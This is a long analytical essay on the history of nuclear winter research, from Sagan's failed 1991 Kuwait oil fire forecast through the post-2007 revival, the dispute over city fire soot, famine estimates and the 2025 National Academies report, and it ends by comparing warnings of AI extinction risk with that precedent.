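He set out his reasoning eight days later in *A Weapon Beyond Control* (Los Angeles Times, 1991). Sunlight would warm the soot and make it rise, and westerly winds would carry it over Iran, India and southern China. Fresh smoke would replace whatever the rain removed, so a lasting pall might cover South Asia and perhaps 20 to 40 per cent of the Northern Hemisphere. A single night of frost could destroy the Asian rice crop.

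Sagan was more careful in print than on television. He admitted that nobody could be certain of so much cooling, but he thought it "likely enough that it should affect the war plans" of both sides. He had argued similarly for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals in 1983, saying that a large enough potential loss justifies action even when it is uncertain. But people could check the 1991 prediction within months by seeing whether the rice had frozen.

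Other scientists disagreed with him at the time. S. Fred Singer, a critic of nuclear winter since 1984, said on *Nightline* that the smoke would rise about 900 metres and rain out within three to five days. *Soot from Kuwaiti oil fires to hit North America in two weeks* (da Silva, 1991) reported a supercomputer forecast by CSIRO, Australia's national research agency. Richard Small of Pacific-Sierra Research, a Californian firm, expected most of the smoke to stay low. The Los Angeles Times' *Kuwait Oil Well Fires Threaten Health, Crops* describes his firm's warning about where the soot would fall.

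| Forecaster | Height and spread of the smoke | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sagan | Perhaps 20 to 40% of the Northern Hemisphere | Harvest failures like those of 1816, above all in South Asia |
| Turco | Upper troposphere, with a thin layer over the whole hemisphere | Middle East up to 3 °C cooler on average; monsoon at risk |
| CSIRO | Most of the hemisphere within 14 days | Some darkening downwind if soot reached the stratosphere |
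| Small and Pacific-Sierra | Mostly below about 3 km | Soot falling on southern Iran, Pakistan and northern India |
| British and German teams | Mainly regional | Local cooling; monsoon unaffected |
| Singer | About 0.9 km, for three to five days | Little beyond the region |
| What happened | Mostly below about 3 km, never seen above 6 km | Strong local cooling; no significant global effect |

Discover concluded that everyone had been wrong in some way, but Sagan was further off than the others. The British and German teams came close, and Singer was right about the rain, although his estimate of the smoke's height was several times too low. Even Turco's calculation was milder than Sagan's statements on television. Turco expected a smoke layer over the hemisphere so thin that "you wouldn't ever notice it in the sky", though he too feared that the smoke would disrupt the monsoon, which depends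 on summer heating of the Tibetan plateau.

### What the aircraft measured

Retreating Iraqi troops damaged 749 wells, tanks and refineries in February 1991 and set 610 of them alight. *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires* (Hobbs and Radke, May 1992) describes flights through the smoke by two research aircraft between 16 May and 12 June 1991. The fires were then burning about 4.6 million barrels of oil a day, slightly less than the United States imported.

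Near the fires, conditions did resemble a small nuclear winter. About 100 kilometres away the optical depth was 2 to 3, and only a tenth of the sunlight got through the thickest smoke. Temperatures in Kuwait were at times 11 °C below normal, and Bahrain had its coldest May on record.

The aircraft never found smoke above about 6 kilometres, even where it had travelled 1,600 kilometres in two days. The stratosphere in that region began at about 13 kilometres. The fires gave off roughly 3,400 tonnes of soot a day, about a twentieth of what some worst-case forecasts had assumed. Nearly a third of the smoke was salt, from brine that came up with the oil. The particles also attracted water, so cloud droplets formed on them easily, and Hobbs and Radke concluded that clouds and rain would have removed them within days.

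Measurements showed that the thick smoke from the Kuwait fires absorbed 75 to 80 per cent of the sunlight. The midday sun warmed it by about 25 °C per day, so it did lift itself a little. But the fires were not intense enough to push it through the stable layers of air low over the Gulf, and it did not stay up long enough to climb far. The Dallas Morning News' *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (1992) oversimplified this when it said that the smoke was not black enough to absorb much heat and so did not lift itself.

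The monsoon did not fail either. Thomas Sullivan, a meteorologist at Livermore, suspected that the smoke had increased rainfall in parts of Asia by seeding clouds. That idea rests on a simulation. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in June 1991 also made it harder to isolate any lasting effect of the fires.

Sagan conceded the error in his book *The Demon-Haunted World* (1995), about four years after the broadcast. He wrote that noon had been pitch black over the Persian Gulf and temperatures had dropped by 4 to 6 °C, but that little smoke had reached the stratosphere and "Asia was spared". He added that he had not stressed enough how uncertain the calculations were.

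### Oil wells and cities

The fires were far too small to test nuclear winter directly. If they had given off 3,400 tonnes of soot a day from late February until 6 November, when crews put out the last one, the total would have been about 0.9 Tg. In 1990 the TTAPS group estimated that a nuclear war would produce 84 Tg, after prompt removal by rain. By the group's 1990 figure for soot's light absorption per gram, the soot from Kuwait would have blocked only a little over 2 per cent of overhead sunlight even if all of it had stayed up and spread evenly over the Northern Hemisphere.

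The fires also behaved differently from a burning city. Each well burned separately for weeks or months, whereas a firestorm heats one huge column of air. The Los Alamos simulations had already suggested that if the amount of smoke was small, rain would soon remove it. The outcome in Kuwait was therefore roughly what people could have expected from one of the best nuclear winter models, although that model had not covered fires that kept adding smoke for months.

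Kuwait did provide a check on one input. The TTAPS group had assumed that burning oil turns 3 to 10 per cent of its mass into soot, with a central figure of 6 per cent. Hobbs and Radke measured only 0.3 to 0.6 per cent in the merged plumes. *Chemical composition of emissions from the Kuwait oil fires* gives a consistent result, with smoke at 2 per cent of the fuel burned and soot at about a fifth of the smoke, or about 0.4 per cent of the fuel. Two fires in pools of spilled oil gave 1.6 and 2.8 per cent. These are the better comparison because most oil fires in a nuclear war would be pool fires.

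If the right figure is 2.2 per cent, the average of the two pools, the soot from oil in the 1990 estimate falls from 36 to 13 Tg, and the total from 105 to 82 Tg. With the group's other assumptions unchanged, the optical depth drops from 2.3 to about 1.8, and the share of direct light that gets through rises from 10 to about 16 per cent, which would still leave the Northern Hemisphere very dark.

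The correction matters much more for the group's claim that a few hundred small weapons could darken the hemisphere by burning refineries. If that calculation also used 6 per cent, correcting it lowers the optical depth from about 1 to less than 0.4 and raises the share of light getting through from 37 to 69 per cent.

Turco told Discover that "comparisons with nuclear winter were irrelevant", because Kuwait produced less than 1 per cent of the smoke expected from a full-scale war. Sagan's newspaper article had not mentioned nuclear winter, and Stars and Stripes (1991) had reported in January that the disruption would be far less serious. But Sagan was the public face of the theory and had just written a book about it. His forecast for Kuwait relied on smoke lifting itself, the same process that was supposed to keep soot aloft after a nuclear war. The Dallas Morning News said he "got burned"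 after expecting the fires to demonstrate nuclear winter.

The newspaper also explained, correctly, that the failed forecast did not refute the theory. But readers who could not judge the physics had a sensible reason to trust Sagan less, because they could assess him only by his record, and his first dated forecast had failed. That failure was good evidence that he tended to be overconfident about smoke, but much weaker evidence about what happens when cities burn.

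### The Academy vote

In the spring of 1992 the National Academy of Sciences declined to admit Sagan. Members normally approve the final list of about 60 candidates as a block. According to his biographers, some members challenged his inclusion, and he then fell short of the required two-thirds majority in a separate vote. The ballot was secret, so nobody can be certain of the reasons.

Lynn Margulis, a biologist who belonged to the Academy and had been Sagan's first wife, blamed jealousy of his fame as well as his outspokenness on nuclear winter. His fame clearly irritated people. The conservative columnist William F. Buckley joked, according to Smithsonian magazine, that Sagan was "so arrogant he might have been confused with, well, me". Other scientists questioned whether his research was distinguished enough. That doubt was much older than nuclear winter, since Harvard had denied him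 tenure in 1968, but his campaign may have strengthened it by taking time from his research. In the early 1980s he told colleagues planning the Galileo space probe that he would do little work on it for about a year, because he was trying to save the world from nuclear war.

The honours given to Sagan's allies suggest that nuclear winter alone did not bar anyone from scientific recognition. The Academy elected Paul Ehrlich in 1985, although he had made even stronger claims than Sagan at the Washington launch. Paul Crutzen, who had joined in the Kuwait forecast, shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on ozone. In 1994 the Academy gave Sagan its Public Welfare Medal, for using science for the public good. His colleagues were apparently willing to reward him as a communicator but not as a researcher. Nuclear winter probably lost him some votes, but the evidence does not show that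 it lost him the election. The effect of the Kuwait forecast is even harder to establish, because the press had reported its failure before the vote but Hobbs and Radke had not yet published their results.

### Why the research stopped

Scouras and colleagues count eleven comprehensive scientific studies of nuclear winter from the Cold War era, by more than 25 researchers in the United States, the Soviet Union, West Germany and Australia. Their wider count, which includes selected policy papers, peaked soon after 1983, fell to one or two publications a year by 1987, and was essentially zero from 1994 to 2006. Government funding, which in the 1980s had come from the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation, among others, also stopped.

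The work stopped for reasons other than a finding that the danger was small. In simulations published in 1991, which modeled the ocean better, the land still cooled by 10 to 20 °C on average, the sea cooled by up to 5 °C as late as twenty months after the smoke's release, and the monsoons shut down.

Scouras and colleagues weigh four explanations for the government's loss of interest. They give most weight to the end of the Cold War, which made a large nuclear war seem improbable and sent research money elsewhere. The second is disagreement over a remedy, because officials regarded very deep cuts to nuclear arsenals as impractical or even dangerous. The third is that large scientific uncertainties persisted, which gave officials who disliked the proposed remedies a convenient reason to dismiss the theory. The fourth is that nuclear winter had been political from the start, which let officials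 dismiss its authors as campaigners. Scouras and colleagues do not list the Kuwait fires, although the fires may have added to the doubts about the science.

The dates support some of this ranking. The decline was nearly complete by 1987, so neither the Kuwait fires nor the end of the Cold War can explain it. By then modellers had done the obvious calculations and scientists had publicly withdrawn the most extreme forecast. The end of the Cold War fits the silence after 1993 better, but it does not explain why the silence lasted so long. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, yet no one published a climate study of a war between them until nine years later. Scouras and colleagues suggest that the attacks of September 2001, and the wars that followed, drew attention away from nuclear arsenals.

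The physicist Frank von Hippel told Retro Report that much of the public came to think nuclear winter was "an exaggerated concern" that they did not have to worry about. This is one man's impression, but it is consistent with the fact that hardly anyone was then publishing research that might have corrected the public's view.

### Confidence in scientists

If the episode damaged trust in science generally, the damage might appear in the General Social Survey, which has asked American adults since 1973 how much confidence they have in the people running various institutions, including the scientific community. The share with "a great deal" of confidence in the scientific community was about 38 per cent in 1982, 44 per cent in 1984, 40 per cent in 1991, 37 per cent in 1993 and 41 per cent in 2006. Most of these differences are close to what chance alone produces in samples of this size. The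 survey can detect large declines, since it recorded a fall in confidence in the press from more than a quarter of adults in 1976 to about a tenth by the mid-1990s.

These figures make it very unlikely that nuclear winter or Kuwait caused a large, lasting loss of confidence in scientists, but they cannot rule out a small one. If one American in ten had followed the Kuwait story, and a quarter of those people had stopped feeling great confidence in scientists, the national figure would have dropped by only 2.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Many other things also affect the answers, including medicine and space flight, and people can admire scientists in general but ignore their forecasts of disaster.

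The national average also doesn't show how trends differed by political group. The sociologist Gordon Gauchat found in 2012 that conservatives had more confidence in science than liberals or moderates in 1974 but the least of the three groups by 2010, while confidence among liberals and moderates stayed roughly stable. Disputes over nuclear weapons and the climate may have contributed, but a gradual decline over decades does not suggest that any single episode caused it.

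### Schneider's dilemma and the climate dispute

Stephen Schneider, who had helped moderate the nuclear winter forecast in 1986, was by then campaigning for cuts in greenhouse gases. In an October 1989 interview with *Discover*, he described a "double ethical bind". He said that he and his colleagues, as scientists, had to tell the whole truth, including their doubts, but that they also wanted to reduce the risk of climate change. That required media coverage, "so we have to offer up scary scenarios" and say little about doubts. Each scientist had to decide on the right balance "between being effective and being honest", he said, adding, "I hope that means being both."

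Critics of climate policy often quoted the lines about scary scenarios without that last sentence. Schneider objected in 1996, in the newsletter of the American Physical Society, that this reversed his meaning. His complaint was fair, since he was describing a temptation and had publicly withdrawn his own side's most frightening forecast in 1986. But the full passage is still uncomfortable, because a "balance" between effectiveness and honesty implies that a scientist might give up some honesty. The final sentence expresses a hope but offers no guidance for when the two conflict.

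Sagan faced that conflict on *Nightline*, where he spoke for about two minutes. Turco complained to Discover that on television "all the contingencies get dropped out" and a scientist gets stuck with one prediction. Sagan had little time, but he could have said in a few seconds that other models showed only local effects.

The damage to credibility then spread to scientists who had made no forecast about Kuwait. Discover wrote in January 1992 that many people might wonder whether to listen to "such apocalyptic weathermen" about global warming. Singer later wrote for the Independent Institute that nuclear winter was "politics disguised as science", and that what he learned from analysing it was useful in his research on global warming. The Marshall Institute had pressed news organisations to balance criticism of missile defence with favourable views, and according to Smithsonian magazine,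 the institute later used the same tactics on climate change.

The novelist Michael Crichton made the fullest use of the episode in "Aliens Cause Global Warming", a lecture at the California Institute of Technology in January 2003. He presented nuclear winter as a case in which scientists had let a good cause replace evidence, and argued that they were doing the same with global warming. He reminded his audience that Sagan had predicted the Kuwait fires would cause a year without a summer, which had not happened. He also repeated some of the hostile remarks that Russell Seitz had collected from famous physicists, although Martin had been unable to confirm most of them.

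Crichton was right about Sagan's forecast, but its failure is a weak argument against climate models. The British and German teams that correctly expected local cooling and a normal monsoon had used more complex computer simulations than Turco's. By 2003 the case for global warming rested on decades of temperature measurements and the work of many separate groups, whereas Sagan had relied on his own group's untested calculation. The episode is better evidence against trusting one prominent scientist's forecast before others have checked it.

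Some climate scientists became more cautious in response to such attacks. According to Smithsonian magazine, the climatologist Michael Mann has written that his colleagues often emphasise best-case scenarios, and others worry that this understates the problem. However, Mann was writing about attacks on climate scientists, and the magazine does not connect their caution to Kuwait.

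## The return of nuclear winter research, 2007 to 2026

The climate models of the 1980s could not track smoke high into the stratosphere, and most could not track it for more than a few months, so they could not show how long a nuclear winter would last. By 2007, when research resumed after a lull of more than a decade, faster computers had removed both limits. The new simulations again predicted more severe effects, but they still depended on an assumption about how high smoke from burning cities would rise.

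### A small war and a large one

Alan Robock of Rutgers University and Owen Toon, one of the original TTAPS authors, led the revival. They began with a war between India and Pakistan. Toon, Turco and others supposed that 100 bombs of 15 kilotons, the size of the Hiroshima bomb, exploded over cities. They assumed that each would burn 13 square kilometres, as at Hiroshima, and that the amount of fuel in a district rises with its population. From this they estimated that the fires would produce 5 Tg of soot. Robock, Oman, Stenchikov and colleagues (2007) then used a NASA climate model to calculate the soot's effect on the weather.

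*Nuclear winter revisited with a modern climate model and current nuclear arsenals* (Robock, Oman and Stenchikov, 2007) used the same model to simulate the climate after a war between the United States and Russia. The model covered the atmosphere up to 80 kilometres and linked it to a full ocean. In the simulations, 50 or 150 Tg of smoke entered the atmosphere over both countries during a week in May, and each simulation ran for ten years.

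| Smoke | Global average cooling | Fall in rain and snow | Time for the smoke to drop to 37% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 1.25 °C | 10% | about 6 years |
| 50 Tg | about half the 150 Tg case | about half the 150 Tg case | 5.5 years |
| 150 Tg | 7 to 8 °C | 45% | 4.6 years |

An even layer of 5 Tg of soot around the whole globe would absorb only about 6 per cent of overhead sunlight. It does harm because it stays up for years, long enough to cool the oceans. In the Los Alamos simulation of the 1980s, rain removed nearly all of the same amount, but that smoke started in the lowest 9 kilometres of the atmosphere. Robock's team placed the soot roughly 9 to 14 kilometres up, above most of the rain. Much of the difference between the two results therefore comes from the starting height.

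In the 150 Tg simulation, summers were more than 20 °C colder over large parts of North America and more than 30 °C colder over much of Eurasia. For comparison, the world was about 5 °C colder on average at the depth of the last ice age. The daily minimum temperature stayed below freezing for more than a year in Iowa and more than two years in Ukraine. Afternoons could be milder, but hardly any crop survives a summer of nightly frost.

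Robock and colleagues chose 150 Tg of smoke because it was near the middle of the range that the TTAPS group had published in 1990; they did not make a new estimate. They treated the smoke as a mixture of soot, other smoke and dust, which absorbs about a third as much light per gram as the soot in the India–Pakistan case. With that absorption, the 150 Tg blocked less light than the TTAPS group's central estimate of 1990. However, they also assumed that all the smoke started just below the stratosphere, which favoured a severe result.

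In 2019 Joshua Coupe, working with Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen, repeated the 150 Tg case with a more detailed model that let the particles grow. According to Robock and colleagues, the smoke fell out sooner than in the NASA model, but the first few years were even colder and drier, with summer temperatures below freezing over much of the Northern Hemisphere. Because both simulations assumed 150 Tg of soot at that height, their agreement is good evidence of how the climate would respond to it but, as in 1983, no evidence that a war would put that much soot there.

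The war assumed to produce 150 Tg of smoke had also changed. In 2007 it involved the world's entire arsenal, about 5,000 megatons. The newer scenario used 4,400 weapons of 100 kilotons each, a total of 440 megatons, less than a tenth as much. The estimate now depended on the assumption that all 4,400 weapons would hit urban targets, in seven countries, which is how the smaller total could produce the same amount of smoke.

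### From soot to famine

Lili Xia of Rutgers led the August 2022 *Nature Food* study that produced the most widely quoted figure of the revival. Her team used crop and fishery models to calculate how many calories each country would have after six injections of soot. The five smaller injections come from wars between India and Pakistan, and the largest comes from Coupe's scenario.

| Soot | Weapons on urban targets | Yield of each | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
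|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Tg | 100 | 15 kt | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 Tg | 250 | 15 kt | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 Tg | 250 | 50 kt | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 Tg | 250 | 100 kt | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 Tg | 500 | 100 kt | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 Tg | 4,400 | 100 kt | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The claim that a nuclear war could starve five billion people comes from the last column. To get that figure, Xia's team assumed that people would eat all stored food within months and that countries would stop trading food. The team also assumed that half of the crops that now feed livestock would go to people, and that each country would give 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many people as it could keep alive and nothing to the rest.

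Some of these assumptions make the death toll too high and others too low. Countries might continue to trade, and farmers might switch to hardier crops, although the team thought a lack of seed, fertiliser and time would make switching very difficult. But no government could ration so efficiently. In a real famine, people who later starved would first eat food that could have kept others alive. The team also left out the collapse of public order, shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactivity, and damage from ultraviolet light.

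Trade affects the estimated death toll most in the smallest war. In 2020 Jonas Jägermeyr and colleagues, including Robock and Toon, simulated the same 5 Tg case but let countries trade. Harvests of the main crops fell by about 12 per cent in a single year, and reserves and trade could offset most of the first year's loss. By the fifth year, 71 countries with a combined 1.3 billion people had lost more than a fifth of their maize and wheat. The figure of 255 million therefore depends heavily on whether governments ban food exports.

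The figure of more than five billion depends much less on how people respond to the food shortage. The United States, Russia and China would each lose more than 90 per cent of their people, and few countries would have any food to export. Even if people ate all the food that households now waste, the total would fall only to 5.1 billion. The number without food does depend on the amount of soot, and falls to 2.1 billion with 37 Tg instead of 150 Tg.

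### The dispute with the weapons laboratories

In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos recalculated the climate effects of a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. They used the same 100 explosions and the same climate model that Michael Mills had used in a 2014 study with Toon and Robock. Mills had found global cooling of 1.1 °C in the first year, growing to 1.6 °C after five years. According to Scouras and colleagues, Reisner's team found modest differences in the first few years, little chance of longer-term effects, and no nuclear winter in any simulation.

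The two teams used the same war scenario and climate model, so the comparison isolates their disagreement over how much soot rises into the upper troposphere and stratosphere. Mills assumed that the soot would start there. Reisner's team simulated a city fire and its plume, and most of the soot stayed too low to have a lasting effect.

The height the soot reaches depends largely on the fuel load, the amount of burnable material per square metre. More fuel makes more soot and a hotter fire, which lifts the soot higher. A modest difference in fuel can therefore have a large effect on the climate, especially if the extra heat turns many separate fires into a firestorm.

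The 5 Tg estimate requires a lot of fuel. If 100 bombs each burn 13 square kilometres, every square metre has to contribute about 3.8 kilograms of soot. With the soot yields and rain losses that the TTAPS group assumed in 1990, that takes about 230 kilograms of fuel per square metre, or a layer of solid wood nearly half a metre thick over the whole area, including streets. Very crowded districts of tall buildings might hold that much fuel, but a suburb would not.

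In 2019 Robock, Toon and Bardeen objected that the Los Alamos fire was "not typical of the type of mass fire likely" in densely populated Indian and Pakistani cities. They thought Reisner's team had used too little fuel and therefore missed the firestorm. The objection is reasonable if the bombs fall on the most crowded districts, as Toon and Turco had assumed, but weaker if they fall on airfields and army bases at the edge of town.

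Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory then published their own calculation in 2020. Like Reisner's team, they simulated the fires and plumes instead of assuming how high the smoke would rise, and they varied the fuel load to see how it affected that height. Their smoke rose high enough to affect the climate more than Los Alamos had found, but the effects did not last as long as in Mills's study. In 2023 Robock and colleagues listed Wagman's study among those that had found "very similar results" to their own. That overstates the agreement, since much of the danger in the 5 Tg case comes from how long the cooling lasts.

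Wildfires provide some outside evidence. In 2017, smoke from fires in Canada rose as high as 23 kilometres as the sun warmed it, and it stayed in the stratosphere for more than eight months. This confirms that dark smoke can lift itself once a fire has carried it high enough. The smoke from the Kuwait oil fires in 1991 never got that high, and it washed out within days. Both cases fit the theory, but neither shows how smoke from a burning city would behave.

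The historian Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, attributes the dispute to where the scientists work. He writes that university researchers tend to find severe cooling, while scientists at the weapons laboratories, which benefit from an aggressive nuclear posture, play it down and do not collaborate with their university counterparts. He rightly says that a preference for moderate estimates is itself a bias. But his account does not fit the weapons laboratory at Livermore well. Wagman's team there found more cooling than Los Alamos did, and MacCracken had calculated a steep drop in temperature at Livermore in 1983.

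### The National Academies report

Congress ordered an independent review in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2021, and the National Academies published it on 25 June 2025. Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects* reported that the Academies released it together with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). The NNSA oversees Los Alamos and Livermore and had funded both laboratories' studies of the India–Pakistan war.

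The committee first used classified information to assess how researchers model the particles from nuclear explosions and fires. It then reviewed the open literature on everything from the choice of targets to the effects on society. It ran no models of its own and did not estimate how much any war would cool the Earth.

The National Academies committee proposed four wars for other researchers to model, with 2,000 warheads, 400, 150 and one. The first two are large and moderate strategic exchanges, and the third is a war between regional powers. The committee assumed that a country would use only half of its stockpile and keep the rest to deter others. It considered today's plausible wars far smaller than those scientists studied in the 1980s.

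These numbers make the largest famine estimate look less like a central estimate. Coupe's scenario put 4,400 weapons on urban targets, more than twice the committee's largest total, and the committee wanted a realistic mix of urban and other targets. At Coupe's rate of about 34,000 tonnes of soot per weapon, 2,000 weapons would produce 68 Tg if all of them hit cities and 34 Tg if half did. The lower amount is close to Xia's 37 Tg case, in which about two billion people had no food. This rough calculation, which accepts the Robock group's view of fires, suggests that a war smaller than the most extreme case could cause a famine on the scale of billions, though probably not five billion deaths.

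The National Academies committee judged that researchers can simulate the climate system relatively well but know much less about fires, ecosystems and human behaviour. It found that fuel in cities is poorly characterised compared with fuel in wild land, and that the removal of smoke by rain is a major unknown. It also cautioned that old city fires may be poor guides because building materials and fire safety have changed. Fire researchers had disagreed about several of these points in the 1980s, and they remained unsettled after four decades of improvements in climate models.

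The committee's main recommendation was a linked series of model comparison projects, a method climate scientists already use to study global warming. In such a project, several teams run the same case through different models, and the spread of their results shows how much depends on the model. Fire modellers would first establish the lowest and highest plausible amounts of soot, climate modellers would use those limits, and crop modellers would use the resulting weather. If Reisner, Wagman and Robock's group all modelled the same city with the same fuel, they could at least find out how much of their disagreement came from their assumptions about fuel and how much from the physics of the plume.

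Congress had asked only about effects other than fallout, so the committee did not consider radioactivity. This makes the report a poor guide to the total harm of a nuclear war. The atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon, a co-author of the report, discussed the omission as a major limitation in a May 2026 interview that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists introduced. She also said the study had made her realise how important fuel loads and rising smoke are.

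Both sides could find support in the report. Exchange Monitor, which covers the nuclear weapons industry, led with the report's advice to concentrate less on extreme cases. It also reported the committee members' view that larger wars would probably affect the whole globe, while the effects of smaller ones would depend on the circumstances. Ross, who is sympathetic to the university scientists, called the report "comprehensive but circumspect" and noted that it mostly avoided saying whose studies were more credible. That restraint makes the report hard to attack as partisan, but it also leaves officials without any estimate of the danger.

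### The claims of 1983 after four decades

Toon, Robock and Turco wrote in *Environmental consequences of nuclear war*, published in Physics Today, that modern climate models confirm the predictions of the 1980s. That is fair for the climate's response to a given amount of soot high in the atmosphere. The TTAPS group was right that sunlight would lift black smoke out of reach of the rain, but it forecast months of darkness and cold, whereas the new models show years. Simulations with 150 Tg of soot also produce the midsummer frosts across whole continents that the label "nuclear autumn" had made people doubt.

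Sagan's threshold of 500 to 2,000 warheads has held up poorly, since Xia's team found that 250 weapons could leave two billion people without food. In the newer studies, damage grows steadily with the amount of soot. If there is a sharp threshold, it may be the fuel load at which a city fire begins to send smoke into the stratosphere, and no arms treaty could limit a city's fuel load. The main lesson of the 100-megaton case, that megatons are a poor guide to harm, has held up better.

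Conditional numerical estimates now support the biologists' warning of mass starvation, but not their statement about extinction. In Xia's worst case, more than a billion people would still have food after two years, and Robock and colleagues write that Argentina, Australia and New Zealand could feed their present populations. Toon and Robock nevertheless compare possible human extinction with the end of the dinosaurs in their 2025 book, *Earth in Flames*. The mechanism is similar, since soot also darkened the Earth after the asteroid struck, but the comparison does not explain why everyone in New Zealand would die.

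### Abolition without an audience

The scientists who revived the research ask for more than Sagan did. He wanted arsenals below a threshold, whereas Robock and his co-authors wrote in 2007 that only disarmament would completely remove the danger. Mills's team called for the elimination of nuclear weapons in 2014, and in 2023 Robock and colleagues urged other scientists to work for it. Their position follows from their results, because if 100 small bombs can cause a famine, hardly any useful arsenal is safe. Critics can still say, as they did in the 1980s, that the scientists combine a scientific finding with a political demand.

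Robock and Toon have also revived Sagan's argument that a first strike would be suicidal, which they call "self-assured destruction". Scouras and colleagues suggest why an American government might not want to publicise that idea. If adversaries thought that fear of nuclear winter would keep the United States from using its weapons, its threat to retaliate might no longer deter them.

The scientists now also present their work to diplomats. Robock or Mills spoke at conferences in Oslo, Nayarit and Vienna in 2013 and 2014, each attended by diplomats from more than 100 countries. Many of the diplomats learned there for the first time that a distant nuclear war could starve their people. In July 2017, 122 countries voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Robock had addressed the negotiators ten days earlier, so his group has a better claim to have influenced this treaty than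 TTAPS has to have influenced the treaties of 1987 and 1991. But none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the 2017 treaty, and it has not eliminated any warheads.

Governments with nuclear weapons have shown much less interest in nuclear winter than they did in the 1980s. Scouras and colleagues found no congressional hearings on the newer studies. Robock's group failed to get money from the departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security. The group continued its research mainly because the Open Philanthropy Project, a private foundation, gave it a large three-year grant after a chance telephone call in 2017 and renewed the grant in 2020. Scouras and colleagues think federal funding would be more likely than private funding to persuade officials to take the results seriously.

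The United Nations may attract more attention. In December 2024 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war. The panel's report is due in 2027 and would be the first UN study of the subject since 1988. According to Ross, China was the only nuclear-armed state to vote for the panel, and the United States abstained.

Some work in 2026 moved away from arms policy. That May, in a series in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the food security researcher Florian Ulrich Jehn argued that countries without nuclear weapons should prepare for a nuclear winter because they have no say in whether one happens. Food reserves and emergency trade agreements would also help after a large volcanic eruption, so the case for them does not depend on resolving the dispute about city fires. The *Bulletin* also asked whether studying wars too small to cause a nuclear winter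 might make such wars more likely, a problem that Sagan's threshold had raised in 1983.

In 2023 Robock and colleagues claimed that nuclear states had not used their weapons because awareness of nuclear winter was "now widespread", though they conceded later in the article that they did not know how to measure their influence. No state used nuclear weapons between the end of the Second World War and 1983 either, before the theory existed.

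### A survey experiment on retaliation

A survey from the same year casts doubt on the claim that awareness is widespread. Ingram (2023), in *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control*, surveyed 3,000 people, half in Britain and half in the United States, through the online polling company Prolific on 25 January 2023. Only 3.2 per cent of the British and 7.5 per cent of the Americans said they knew a lot about nuclear winter from recent media. Slightly more said they knew about it from the 1980s, at 5.4 and 9.1 per cent.

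The survey also included an experiment. Ingram, of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had half the people in each country answer questions about nuclear winter and then spend a minute looking at two graphics based on Xia's study. Everyone then read fictional news reports in which Russia exploded three Hiroshima-sized weapons over Ukraine and killed at least 15,000 people. They rated possible responses, including a nuclear strike on Russia.

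SciTechDaily's *Experts Warn That Public Awareness of “Nuclear Winter” Too Low* (2023) gives the percentages who supported a nuclear strike.

| Group | Without the graphics | With the graphics |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 20.8% | 18.1% |
| United States | 21.0% | 17.6% |
| British Conservative voters | 33.3% | 22.3% |
| US Democratic voters | 24.6% | 15.8% |

The university's press release correctly described the national results as relative falls of 13 and 16 per cent, but in absolute terms only about three people in a hundred answered differently. Ingram states that all the results are statistically significant at the 95 per cent level, but the national ones are not significant by the usual two-sided test. On the published counts, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large about 8 per cent of the time in the United States and 15 per cent in Britain. For the two countries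 together, the figure is about 2 per cent, so there probably was a small effect.

Oddly, the decline in support among Americans came entirely from Democrats. The number of supporters fell from 96 to 66 among Democrats and from 158 to 131 in the whole American sample, so it rose slightly among everyone else, from 62 to 65. Either the graphics persuaded only voters for the president's party, or part of the Democratic result is chance.

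ScienceAlert notes that the report had not been peer reviewed. People who saw the graphics were first asked to estimate how many would die of blast, radiation and starvation, so the design cannot separate the effect of the graphics from the effect of those questions. The questionnaire also asked everyone how much the risk of a global famine had influenced their choices. Ingram does not report the answers, which could have shown whether the graphics worked by making people worry about famine.

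## Estimates of AI catastrophe, 2023 to 2026, set against the precedent

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of human extinction from artificial intelligence in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2023) counted more than 300 signatories, including Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies most modern AI. The centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, called the situation "reminiscent of atomic scientists issuing warnings about the very technologies they've created" (CNN 2023).

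That comparison fits people who build AI better than it fits the TTAPS group, who had not built nuclear weapons. Other writers have compared AI directly with nuclear winter and drawn different lessons.

### What other writers have made of the comparison

Two security experts, Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack, objected to the 2023 statement in *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in February 2024. They thought the statement likened AI to the sudden destruction of a nuclear attack and so risked repeating the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the worst moments of the arms race. They preferred nuclear winter as a model because its harm spreads through global systems in complicated and uncertain ways. Their examples of similar harm from AI were disinformation, polarising social media algorithms and mass-produced fake media.

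The comparison works well for how harm might spread, since a nuclear winter could starve countries that took no part in the war. It works less well for the evidence, because scientists could calculate, at least roughly, each step from burning city to failed harvest, and nobody has a comparable calculation from disinformation to the breakdown of a society. Nuclear winter produced some all-or-nothing thinking too, because Sagan's threshold divided arsenals by whether they could cause the catastrophe.

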